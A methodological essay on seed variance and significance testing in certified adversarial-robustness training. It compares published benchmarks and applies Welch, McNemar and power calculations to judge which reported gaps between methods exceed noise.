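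The obstacle to running more seeds is the time they take. At the training and verification times that Mao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, ten seeds of IBP at 8/255 would take about 83 hours, but ten seeds of MTL-IBP at 2/255 would take about 850, nearly 90% of it for verification. A shorter verification time limit could free up time for some of the extra seeds. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the same configurations still performed best, and verifying their MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311.

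### The measured deviations

The table lists the standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds, in percentage points. "IBP" means the version with Shi and colleagues' initialization and regularizers, and its CIFAR-10 rows are for the 160-epoch schedule. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Source | Test | Network | Runs | Plain IBP | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
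|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST 0.1 | CNN-7 | 3 | – | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST 0.3 | CNN-7 | 3 | – | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Jovanović and colleagues | MNIST 0.3 | Small convolutional | 10 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jovanović and colleagues | MNIST 0.3 | Small fully connected | 10 | 2.45 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
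| Shi and colleagues | MNIST 0.4 | CNN-7 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 | – | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | MNIST 0.4 | Wide-ResNet | 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.15 | – | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | MNIST 0.4 | ResNeXt | 3 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.78 | – | – | – | – |
| Jovanović and colleagues | FashionMNIST 0.3 | Small convolutional | 10 | 0.86 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jovanović and colleagues | FashionMNIST 0.3 | Small fully connected | 10 | 1.82 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
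| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CNN-7 | 3 | – | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CNN-7 | 3 | – | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CNN-7 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | – | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 3 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 | – | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255 | ResNeXt | 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.11 | – | – | – | – |
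| Mao and colleagues | TinyImageNet 1/255 | CNN-7 | 3 | – | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Tuned configurations | CNN-7 | 3 | – | up to 0.5 | up to 0.5 | up to 0.5 | – | – | up to 0.5 |

The last row is a single maximum, about 0.5 points, which Kaulen and colleagues give for all their methods together.

On CNN-7, the deviations range from 0.03 to 0.22 points on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. Some other networks vary more on MNIST. With plain IBP, the deviation is 0.94 on ResNeXt, and 0.56 and 2.45 on the two small networks of Jovanović and colleagues. The initialization and regularizers seem to reduce the deviation of ResNeXt on MNIST, which falls to 0.17, but they have no such effect on CNN-7. The length of training makes no clear difference. In the 70-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the deviations were between 0.10 and 0.59 points.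 Compared with the 160-epoch runs, they were smaller on CNN-7 but mostly larger on ResNeXt.

Three runs are too few to show, for example, that TAPS is much steadier than IBP at 2/255, even though their deviations in the table are 0.09 and 0.68. The largest of the six methods' deviations is 7.6 times the smallest. If all six methods had the same true deviation, three-run estimates would still produce a ratio at least this large about one time in five.

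If the six methods have similar standard deviations, it makes sense to pool them by averaging the variances and taking the square root. Each method contributes two degrees of freedom, so the pooled estimate has twelve and a far narrower confidence interval.

| Test, CNN-7 | Pooled standard deviation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
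| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.58 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.43 |

The estimate is better for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs in twelve versions, with five seeds each, across their ablation experiments and their test of lambda-zero. Pooling these 60 runs gives 0.32 points, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.40. A third of a point can serve as a default for this setting.

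The number of runs, n, has to be reported with the deviation, because a tiny deviation can simply mean that there were few runs. For a network whose normalization layers shift values but do not rescale them, they also report a deviation of 0.02 points without giving n. If the true deviation is about 0.3, five runs would produce a deviation that small less than once in 10,000 tries, but two runs would do so about once in twenty.

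### Why MNIST varies less

Networks can differ in certified accuracy only if some certify images that others don't, and MNIST has few such images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks, one per method, certified each test image.

| Test | Certified by all six | Certified by none | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 9,743 | 93 | 164 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 9,180 | 452 | 368 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 4,311 | 2,350 | 3,339 |
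| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 2,268 | 5,206 | 2,526 |

If changing the seed were like tossing an independent fair coin for each of the m disputed images, the number certified would have a standard deviation of √m/2. For MNIST at 0.3, this is √368/2, or about 9.6 images (0.10 points). The same calculation gives 0.06 points for MNIST at 0.1, 0.29 points for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 0.25 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

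These estimates are crude because they use disagreements between methods rather than between seeds, but they are close to the pooled deviations of 0.12, 0.06, 0.42 and 0.35. On CIFAR-10, the measured deviations are somewhat higher than the estimates. If images varied independently, treating each disputed image as a fair coin flip would give the largest possible deviation. The higher values therefore suggest that results on different images also change together, probably because some seeds produce a network that is slightly better on many images at once.

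### The seed used for tuning tends to be a lucky one

Jovanović and colleagues tuned their settings on one seed, and on both MNIST networks that seed was the best of the ten. They expected this, because tuning selects settings that work well with the seed in use. The effect was large on the fully connected network, where IBP reached 74.0% in the paper's main results but averaged 70.7% over the ten seeds.

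They conclude that seed variation does not change their findings. That holds for the convolutional network, but less clearly for the fully connected one. There, IBP's main result of 70.5% is 3.5 points above that of a CROWN-IBP variant that keeps its linear bounds to the end of training. That result comes from IBP's best run, and using IBP's mean instead shrinks the lead to 0.2 points. On FashionMNIST, where they reused the MNIST settings instead of tuning again, the same seed was below average for the fully connected network, and using the mean moves IBP from just behind the variant to just ahead. The variant has only one run per network, so whether those runs were above or below average is unknown.

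The same effect appears in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues. They tuned every method with one fixed seed and used that seed for their main results, then reported three-seed averages separately. The main result beats the average in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and test, compared with about 15 expected if the fixed seed had no advantage. The average advantage is 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.18 at 8/255. For IBP at 2/255 it is 0.67 points (55.99% against an average of 55.32%).

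The same problem affects automated searches over configurations. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during their search, so chance could place a mediocre configuration among the best or eliminate a good one. When they retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy, which had not been the case in the search. Averaging over several seeds during the search would help, but they considered this too computationally intensive.

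Measuring the mean and deviation on new seeds avoids bias from tuning. Including the tuning seed raises the mean because the settings were chosen to do well on that seed, and with only three runs it counts for a third of the mean.

### A deviation of 28.9 points

All these numbers seem far too small given a recent result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks with different seeds. The standard deviation was only 0.057 points for clean accuracy but 28.9 points for certified accuracy. The best and worst networks differed by 83 points in certified accuracy.

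The networks were small four-layer ResNets. For each one, Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment on photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they show frost. Clean accuracy on these images had a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
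|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

Unlike the networks in the earlier table, these had ordinary training. Nothing in their loss favored weights that make verification easier, so changing the seed could make a network easier or harder to certify without affecting its clean accuracy. Certified training includes all or part of the bounds in the loss, which pushes the network towards weights that are easier to verify, whatever the seed.

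The deviation between seeds also depends on the test radius. The largest radius tested on MNIST, 0.008, is less than a tenth of the smaller standard one. Between 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. Two networks whose certification breaks down at radii only 0.001 apart can therefore differ by 30 points or more when tested in between. The deviation would be small well below this range, where nearly every image should be certifiable, and well above it, where almost none should be. At the standard radii, Mao and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images, even for adversarially trained networks.

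Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the MNIST test images, or 84% on the Mars images, so the networks could differ in length of training as well as in seed.

Direct measurements on certified networks show much less variation in certified accuracy. In the MNIST runs of Mao and colleagues at radius 0.3, it varied by only 0.05 to 0.21 points between seeds, while clean accuracy varied by 0.02 to 0.06 points, much as it did for Le and Cao. Only 0.4% to 0.8% of the images, depending on the method, were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so differences in how easily a network can be verified could not have changed certified accuracy by tens of points.

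I would therefore not use 28.9 points as the noise level for certified training. Le and Cao compare it with the gains in certified training papers, but those gains come from a different kind of network. The experiment does establish that similar clean accuracy is not evidence of similar certified accuracy. It also gives a reason to measure the deviation separately at each radius, especially where certified accuracy falls steeply.

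So far, methods with a very weak IBP loss don't seem to behave more like ordinary training across seeds, though one might expect them to. The three-seed runs of Kaulen and colleagues, whose variation was at most about 0.5 points, include MTL-IBP configurations with alpha close to 0.001. The variation could be different with a fast verifier, which misses most of the certifiable images on such networks.

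### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

One way to handle seed variation is to train several networks and keep the best. The chosen network's certificates are valid, but its advantage may be specific to the images used to choose it. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves and correlating the ten networks' certified accuracies on one half with those on the other.

On MNIST, the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars images, it ranged from 0.311 at a radius of 0.0006 to 0.834 at 0.0003. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well by chance cannot be relied on to do well again.

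The coin-toss calculation helps explain the contrast. If the seed affected the result on each of 100 images independently, the standard deviation could be at most √100/2 = 5 images, or 5 points. The MNIST deviations are four to six times that, which is possible only if some networks are easier to certify overall, and such a difference shows up on any set of images. Most of the Mars deviations are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so chance on individual images could account for much of the variation there. The correlation of 0.311 is also imprecise because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

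None of the studies in the table of deviations ran this test on networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, the coin-toss estimates would explain about half of the pooled variance. If that is right, a seed that leads by half a point on the test images would lead by about a quarter of a point on new ones.

### Variation that a seed does not control

A fixed seed doesn't make a run on a graphics processor fully repeatable. The processor adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences in training are usually far smaller, but each weight update builds on the last, so they can grow over the tens of thousands of updates in a long run.

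Kaulen and colleagues did not measure how large the resulting differences are. That would require training several networks with the same seed and calculating the standard deviation of their results. Most comparisons don't need this measurement, because runs with different seeds also differ in their rounding, so the standard deviation across seeds already includes both effects. Using the same seed for two methods does not remove the noise from their comparison. Software settings that force a fixed order make a run repeatable on the same machine, but they only select one of the possible outcomes, which may be unusually good by chance.

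Switching from one thorough verifier to another changes certified accuracy very little. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and a second verifier, OVAL, on one network for each CIFAR-10 radius. The two disagreed on 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255, so the choice of verifier could change certified accuracy by at most 0.15 and 0.09 percentage points, respectively.

Changing the training code can affect results much more than changing the seed. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in CTRAIN, their software library, to check that their improvements did not come from the code. They evaluated the networks with CROWN alone. The table shows the four cases where the published figure is reasonably comparable. Results are in per cent and changes are in percentage points.

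| Test | Method | Published certified accuracy | Retrained | Change in certified | Change in clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 52.85 | 53.21 | +0.36 | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 51.35 | 50.09 | −1.26 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 34.97 | 33.63 | −1.34 | −0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 34.64 | 32.33 | −2.31 | +0.99 |

They call the differences negligible. This does little harm for their purpose, because three of the four retrained networks did worse, so the new code doesn't seem to inflate results. But a difference of 2.31 points is more than six times the pooled deviation across seeds at 8/255, and it is larger than most of the gaps between methods at that radius.

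Part of the loss comes from comparing a single run with the best of several. The published 34.97% for IBP is the best of five runs, whose average was 34.42%, so the retrained network is only 0.8 points below that average. According to Mao and colleagues, results in earlier papers were generally the best of three seeds, which would raise a figure by about 0.3 points if the standard deviation is 0.35. That still leaves about two points of MTL-IBP's loss unexplained. Its clean accuracy rose by a point, so the same alpha may have restricted the weights less in the new code. A more thorough verifier might also have narrowed the gap, because 5.7% of the images were neither certified by CROWN nor successfully attacked.

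Other attempts to move settings between codebases range from near-perfect agreement to outright failure. Mao and colleagues reproduced a published IBP result on MNIST to within 0.08 points. They also trained CNN-5, a smaller five-layer network, in both their own code and that of De Palma's group, using settings tuned for CNN-7. Judging by the accuracies, this test was probably on MNIST at 0.3.

| Method | Certified accuracy, Mao's code (%) | Certified accuracy, De Palma's code (%) | Difference (points) |
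|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88 | 81.81 | 11.07 |
| SABR | 92.62 | 90.87 | 1.75 |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49 | 91.45 | 1.04 |

All three differences are many times the seed deviations for CNN-7 on MNIST. The comparison probably favours Mao's code, since the settings came from a search that used it. The IBP run in the other code also seems to have gone wrong, as its clean accuracy is only 93.16%, compared with 98.19% in Mao's. IBP ranks first in Mao's code but last by nine points in the other.

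## Testing whether a difference between methods exceeds the noise

The difference between two results is noisier than either result alone. If certified accuracy has a seed standard deviation of 0.35 points for each of two methods, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(0.35² + 0.35²), or 0.49 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than half a point in about three comparisons out of ten. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise, and the right test depends on how many runs each result is based on.

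### Several runs of each method

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by the noise in that gap. For methods A and B with means x̄, standard deviations s and n runs each,

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

The value that t must exceed depends on the degrees of freedom,

df = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

Any statistics program can compute a p-value from t and df. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. People usually call a gap significant if p is below 0.05.

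On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report 64.00 ± 0.37% for MTL-IBP, 63.62 ± 0.22% for SABR and 61.37 ± 0.09% for TAPS, with three seeds each.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Noise in the gap | t | df | t needed | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP and SABR | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 3.3 | 3.04 | 0.22 | −0.38 to 1.14 |
| MTL-IBP and TAPS | 2.63 | 0.22 | 11.96 | 2.2 | 3.90 | 0.005 | 1.77 to 3.49 |

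MTL-IBP is clearly better than TAPS here. Its lead over SABR could easily be chance, but the runs don't show that the two methods are equal, because the interval also includes a lead of more than a point.

Welch's test relies on each method's own deviation, which three runs measure badly. The pooled deviations from the previous section are more reliable. With their twelve degrees of freedom, t has to exceed only 2.18, and a gap between two three-run averages is significant if it exceeds

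2.18 · s · √(2/3) = 1.78 · s.

That limit is right for one comparison planned in advance. Six methods form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, the difference in at least one pair would still exceed the limit about one time in three. Tukey's method corrects for this by raising the limit to 2.74 · s. The table applies both limits to the three-seed averages.

| Test, CNN-7 | Pooled deviation | Limit for one pair (points) | Pairs beyond it | Limit for all 15 pairs (points) | Pairs beyond it |
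|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.16 | 6 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 12 | 1.16 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.97 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 12 | 0.71 | 10 |

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP differs significantly from each of the other five methods, but the differences among those five are not significant. At 2/255, the differences among MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR are not significant, but every other pair of methods differs significantly. On MNIST at 0.3, no difference is significant after the correction.

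Some papers compare confidence intervals instead of running a test. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains networks partly to imitate the inner features of a teacher, a second, adversarially trained network. He adds this to several methods and highlights a gain only if the 95% intervals with and without the teacher don't overlap. This cautious rule misses some real differences. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, four runs of SABR reached 64.33 ± 0.61% with a teacher and 63.54 ± 0.46% without one. The intervals overlap, so the gain is not highlighted. If the intervals come from the t distribution, as they should with four runs, dividing each half-width by 3.18 gives the standard error of each average. Welch's test then gives t = 3.29 and p ≈ 0.02.

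### New runs against one published number

Authors often repeat their own method several times but have only a single published figure for the older one. It is tempting to treat that figure as exact. But another run of the older method would have given a different number, so the test has to allow for that run's noise too:

t = (x̄ − y) / (s · √(1 + 1/n)),

where y is the published figure and x̄, s and n describe the new runs. The 1 under the root is the noise in the published run, and 1/n is the noise in the new average. The formula assumes that both methods have the same seed deviation, and t has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

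Mao and colleagues compare their three-seed averages with earlier publications and write that most of the differences exceed three standard deviations. Of their 30 combinations of method and test, 23 improved on the published figure, and 15 of those gains are larger than three standard deviations. A gain of that size would be strong evidence if the standard deviation were known, but here it is estimated from three runs. For significance at the 5% level, t must then exceed 4.30, so a gain has to exceed 4.30 · √(4/3), or almost five, estimated standard deviations. A gap of exactly three has a p-value of 0.12.

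Two of the gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show the difference this makes.

| Method | Published (%) | New average (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in deviations | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 2.47 | 3.6 | 3.15 | 0.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 0.22 |

Neither gain is significant on these three runs alone, even though the first is larger than three deviations. Only eight of the 23 gains pass the stricter limit. With the pooled deviations, twelve pass, and IBP's gain is then clear (t = 5.1).

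Passing the test means only that the gain is probably not seed noise. For IBP, much of the gain probably comes from the verifier. The published 52.85% used IBP bounds alone, and MN-BaB certified 1.77 points more than those bounds on the benchmark's main IBP network. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.70 points, below the 1.06 needed to pass with the pooled deviation.

### Comparing with the best of several runs

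If a paper reports only its best run, the figure is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed results, the expected excess is as follows.

| Runs | Expected excess of the best run, in deviations | In points, for a deviation of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 |

If one group reports the best of five runs and another reports a single run of an equally good method, the first group's result will be better five times out of six.

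Shi and colleagues report both the average and the best run, including the best because the main results in earlier papers had no repeats. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of their five runs is 0.55 points above the average of 34.42 ± 0.32%. With a standard deviation of 0.32, the best of five runs would be expected to exceed the average by 0.37 points, so this one was luckier than usual.

They almost certainly calculated their standard deviations with a divisor of n instead of the usual n − 1. On Wide-ResNet, three runs averaged 34.09% with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the best reached 34.28%, which is 1.36 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of three, no value can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean with a divisor of n − 1, but the limit is 1.41 with a divisor of n. Their five-run standard deviations are therefore about 11% too low, and the 0.32 for CNN-7 should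 be 0.36. The same correction raises the pooled standard deviation of their 60 runs from 0.32 to 0.36, close to the 0.35 from the other benchmark.

Best-of-n reporting can also hide a real improvement. If MTL-IBP's published 63.24% was the best of three runs, as earlier figures generally were, its average was probably about 0.85 × 0.42 = 0.36 points lower, and the gain at 2/255 is 1.12 points instead of 0.76. The best of three varies less than a single run, with a deviation of 0.75 · s, so the noise in the gap is

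0.42 · √(1/3 + 0.75²) = 0.40 points.

This gives t = 2.8, above the critical value of 2.18. If 63.24% was a single run, the pooled deviation gives t = 1.6 and the gain could be due to chance.

### Testing on the same images

Seeds are only one source of noise. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling and hyperparameter choices also affect results markedly. They think repeated trials should ideally vary all of these, but that doing so takes too much compute to be practical.

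The test images are a sample too. If a network would certify a share p of all possible images, the certified accuracy on N test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

A rate of p = 0.64 measured on N = 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. If two networks with about this rate were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.68 points from chance alone, which would be too much noise to support most of the published rankings.

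Researchers test all the methods on the same images, and certified networks tend to fail on the same ones. The table breaks down the counts from the previous section by how many of the six networks certify each image, and adds the counts Mao and colleagues calculated for networks that fail independently.

| Networks that certify the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
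| MNIST 0.3, observed | 452 | 73 | 53 | 51 | 80 | 111 | 9,180 |
| MNIST 0.3, if independent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 | 445 | 2,698 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, observed | 2,350 | 653 | 520 | 564 | 708 | 894 | 4,311 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, if independent | 35 | 330 | 1,296 | 2,704 | 3,163 | 1,965 | 507 |

An image that both networks certify, or that neither certifies, adds nothing to the difference between them. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other images. If b images have a certificate only from network A and c only from network B,

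z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

For example, the benchmark's CNN-7 trained with IBP fails to certify 620 MNIST images at radius 0.3, a smaller CNN-5 fails on 771, and both fail on 526. CNN-7 alone certifies 771 − 526 = 245 images, and CNN-5 alone certifies 620 − 526 = 94. This gives z = (245 − 94)/√(245 + 94) = 8.2. Treating the two results as if they came from separate test sets would give z = 4.2.

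The six MNIST networks at 0.3 disagree on 368 images in total, so the noise in the difference between any two is at most √368, or 19 images (0.19 points). The counts in the table also give the average number of disagreements per pair, because when k of the six networks certify an image, k(6 − k) of the 15 pairs disagree on it. The next table compares the resulting noise with two other noise figures, all in percentage points.

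| Test | Images on which an average pair disagrees | Noise, same test images | Noise, separate test images | Seed noise between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 73 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 163 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1,509 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1,120 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

As the last column shows, McNemar's test compares two particular networks and does not account for variation between training runs. In the main results at 2/255, MTL-IBP certifies 80 more images than SABR. If these two networks disagree on as many images as an average pair, z is 80/√1,509 = 2.06 and the difference is just significant. But over three seeds the gap was only 0.38 points, with a p-value of 0.22. So the MTL-IBP network is probably better than the SABR network, but the two methods may be equally good. McNemar's test is therefore useful for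 choosing which trained network to deploy, but choosing a training method requires a comparison across seeds.

The two kinds of noise would be closer if seeds affected each image separately. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines this for 60,000 ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10. If errors on different images are independent across runs, the variance of the error rate between runs is

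(1/N²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. One image, which 36.2% of the networks classified correctly, adds 0.638 × 0.362 = 0.23 to the sum, close to the maximum of 0.25. After the full 64 epochs of training, the formula fitted the real variation closely. Two runs of one method would then disagree on about 2 · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) images, and McNemar's noise would match the seed noise. The certified networks on CIFAR-10 don't fit this picture, since their seed noise is about one and a half times as large as the noise from disagreements, even though those disagreements include differences between methods.

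With several runs per method, each test image has a difference between methods, which is the share of A's runs that certify it minus the share of B's. The standard deviation of these N differences, divided by √N, estimates how much noise the choice of test images adds to the gap between A and B. Welch's test accounts for the noise from seeds.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A test can miss a real difference if there are too few runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level, each method needs about

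n = 15.7 · (σ/Δ)² + 1

runs, where σ is the seed standard deviation. The 15.7 is 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)², and the extra run allows for having to estimate σ. For σ = 0.35 and a gap of 0.5 points, the first term is 7.7, so each method needs nine runs. For a gap of 0.3 points it is 21.4, which means 23 runs. The formula is slightly too low when it gives fewer than about five runs, and the table corrects for this.

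| Test | Deviation | Runs for a 1-point gap | Runs for 0.5 points | Runs for 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.26 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.35 | 4 | 9 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.42 | 5 | 13 | 32 |

On MNIST at 0.3, where the deviation is 0.12, four runs are enough to detect 0.3 points, but detecting 0.1 takes 24.

Few groups can afford the last column. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, training and verifying 32 seeds would take about 2,700 hours.

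With the usual three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.35 points, a true gap of half a point has only about a one-in-four chance of being statistically significant. The measured gap would have to be about 0.8 points to reach significance, so any half-point improvement that does reach it will be overestimated by at least about 0.3 points.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example from deep reinforcement learning, where scores vary far more. Two versions of an algorithm showed no significant difference with five seeds each, but did with ten. The ten-seed averages were 3,690 and 5,323, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0037. Recomputing Welch's test from the printed averages and deviations gives t = 2.85 and a p-value of about 0.011, which leads to the same conclusion.

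### Half a point as a fixed threshold

Kaulen and colleagues call a difference from earlier results significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation across seeds in their own runs. This is a sensible first filter, but it is lenient because the difference between two results varies more than a single result does. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.71, and equally good methods will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time.

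| Seed deviation of each run | Where it applies | Chance that equal methods differ by more than 0.5 points | Gap needed at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | MNIST 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | TinyImageNet 1/255 | 17% | 0.72 |
| 0.35 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 32% | 0.98 |
| 0.42 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 40% | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | Largest in Kaulen's runs | 48% | 1.39 |

The threshold is thus too strict for MNIST at 0.3 and too lenient for the rest. The leniency matters for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Kaulen and colleagues reached 64.44%, compared with 63.61% in Mao's benchmark. This gain of 0.83 points exceeds their threshold but not the 1.17 points needed when comparing two single runs. The choice of threshold doesn't affect their largest gains, such as the 2.94 points by which their MTL-IBP network beats Mao's on TinyImageNet.

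### Which published gaps pass

In the newest results, the claimed improvements have become small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which combines the IBP loss with a loss that pulls the network's predictions on attacked images towards a teacher's predictions on the clean ones. The paper reports the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all five standard tests. On MNIST, AD-CERT leads the best earlier result by one image at 0.1 and three images at 0.3. On the other tests, it leads CC-Dist, De Palma's main method with a teacher, by 0.48 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.32 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.31 points on TinyImageNet.

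This comparison is unfair to AD-CERT in one respect, because the CC-Dist figures appear to come from the first of De Palma's six runs, which was above average on all three tests. The clean accuracies match that run exactly. Against the six-run averages, AD-CERT leads by 0.65, 0.79 and 0.58 points. With the pooled deviations, these leads give t = 1.4, 2.1 and 2.1, all below the limit of 2.18. With the deviations implied by De Palma's own intervals, the first and third leads just pass and the second does not. Melis and colleagues also report two figures for AD-CERT at 8/255 with the same settings, 35.84% and 35.60%. The difference between them is three quarters as large as the lead they claim there.

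A claim based on five tests also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each of the five needs a p-value below 0.01. None of AD-CERT's leads has a p-value that low.

The table below sorts some well-known gaps. "Clear" means the gap would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 18 rows. "Doubtful" means seed noise could explain it, and "undecidable" means the published figures don't allow a fair test.

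| Gap | Test | Size (points) | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP over IBP | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 8.68 | Mao and colleagues, 3 runs each | Clear |
| MTL-IBP over TAPS | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2.63 | Same | Clear |
| MTL-IBP over SABR | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.38 | Same | Doubtful |
| MTL-IBP over STAPS | TinyImageNet 1/255 | 5.46 | Same | Clear |
| MTL-IBP over IBP | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.24 | Same | Doubtful |
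| IBP over CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 2.50 | Same | Clear |
| TAPS over IBP | MNIST 0.1 | 0.25 | Same | Clear |
| TAPS over IBP | MNIST 0.3 | 0.08 | Same | Doubtful |
| Improved IBP over plain IBP, 160 epochs | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1.43 | Shi and colleagues, 5 runs each | Clear |
| CC-Dist over the same method without a teacher | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.92 | De Palma, 6 runs each | Clear |
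| CC-Dist over the same method without a teacher | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.16 | Same | Doubtful |
| AD-CERT over CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.48 | Melis and colleagues, single figures | Doubtful |
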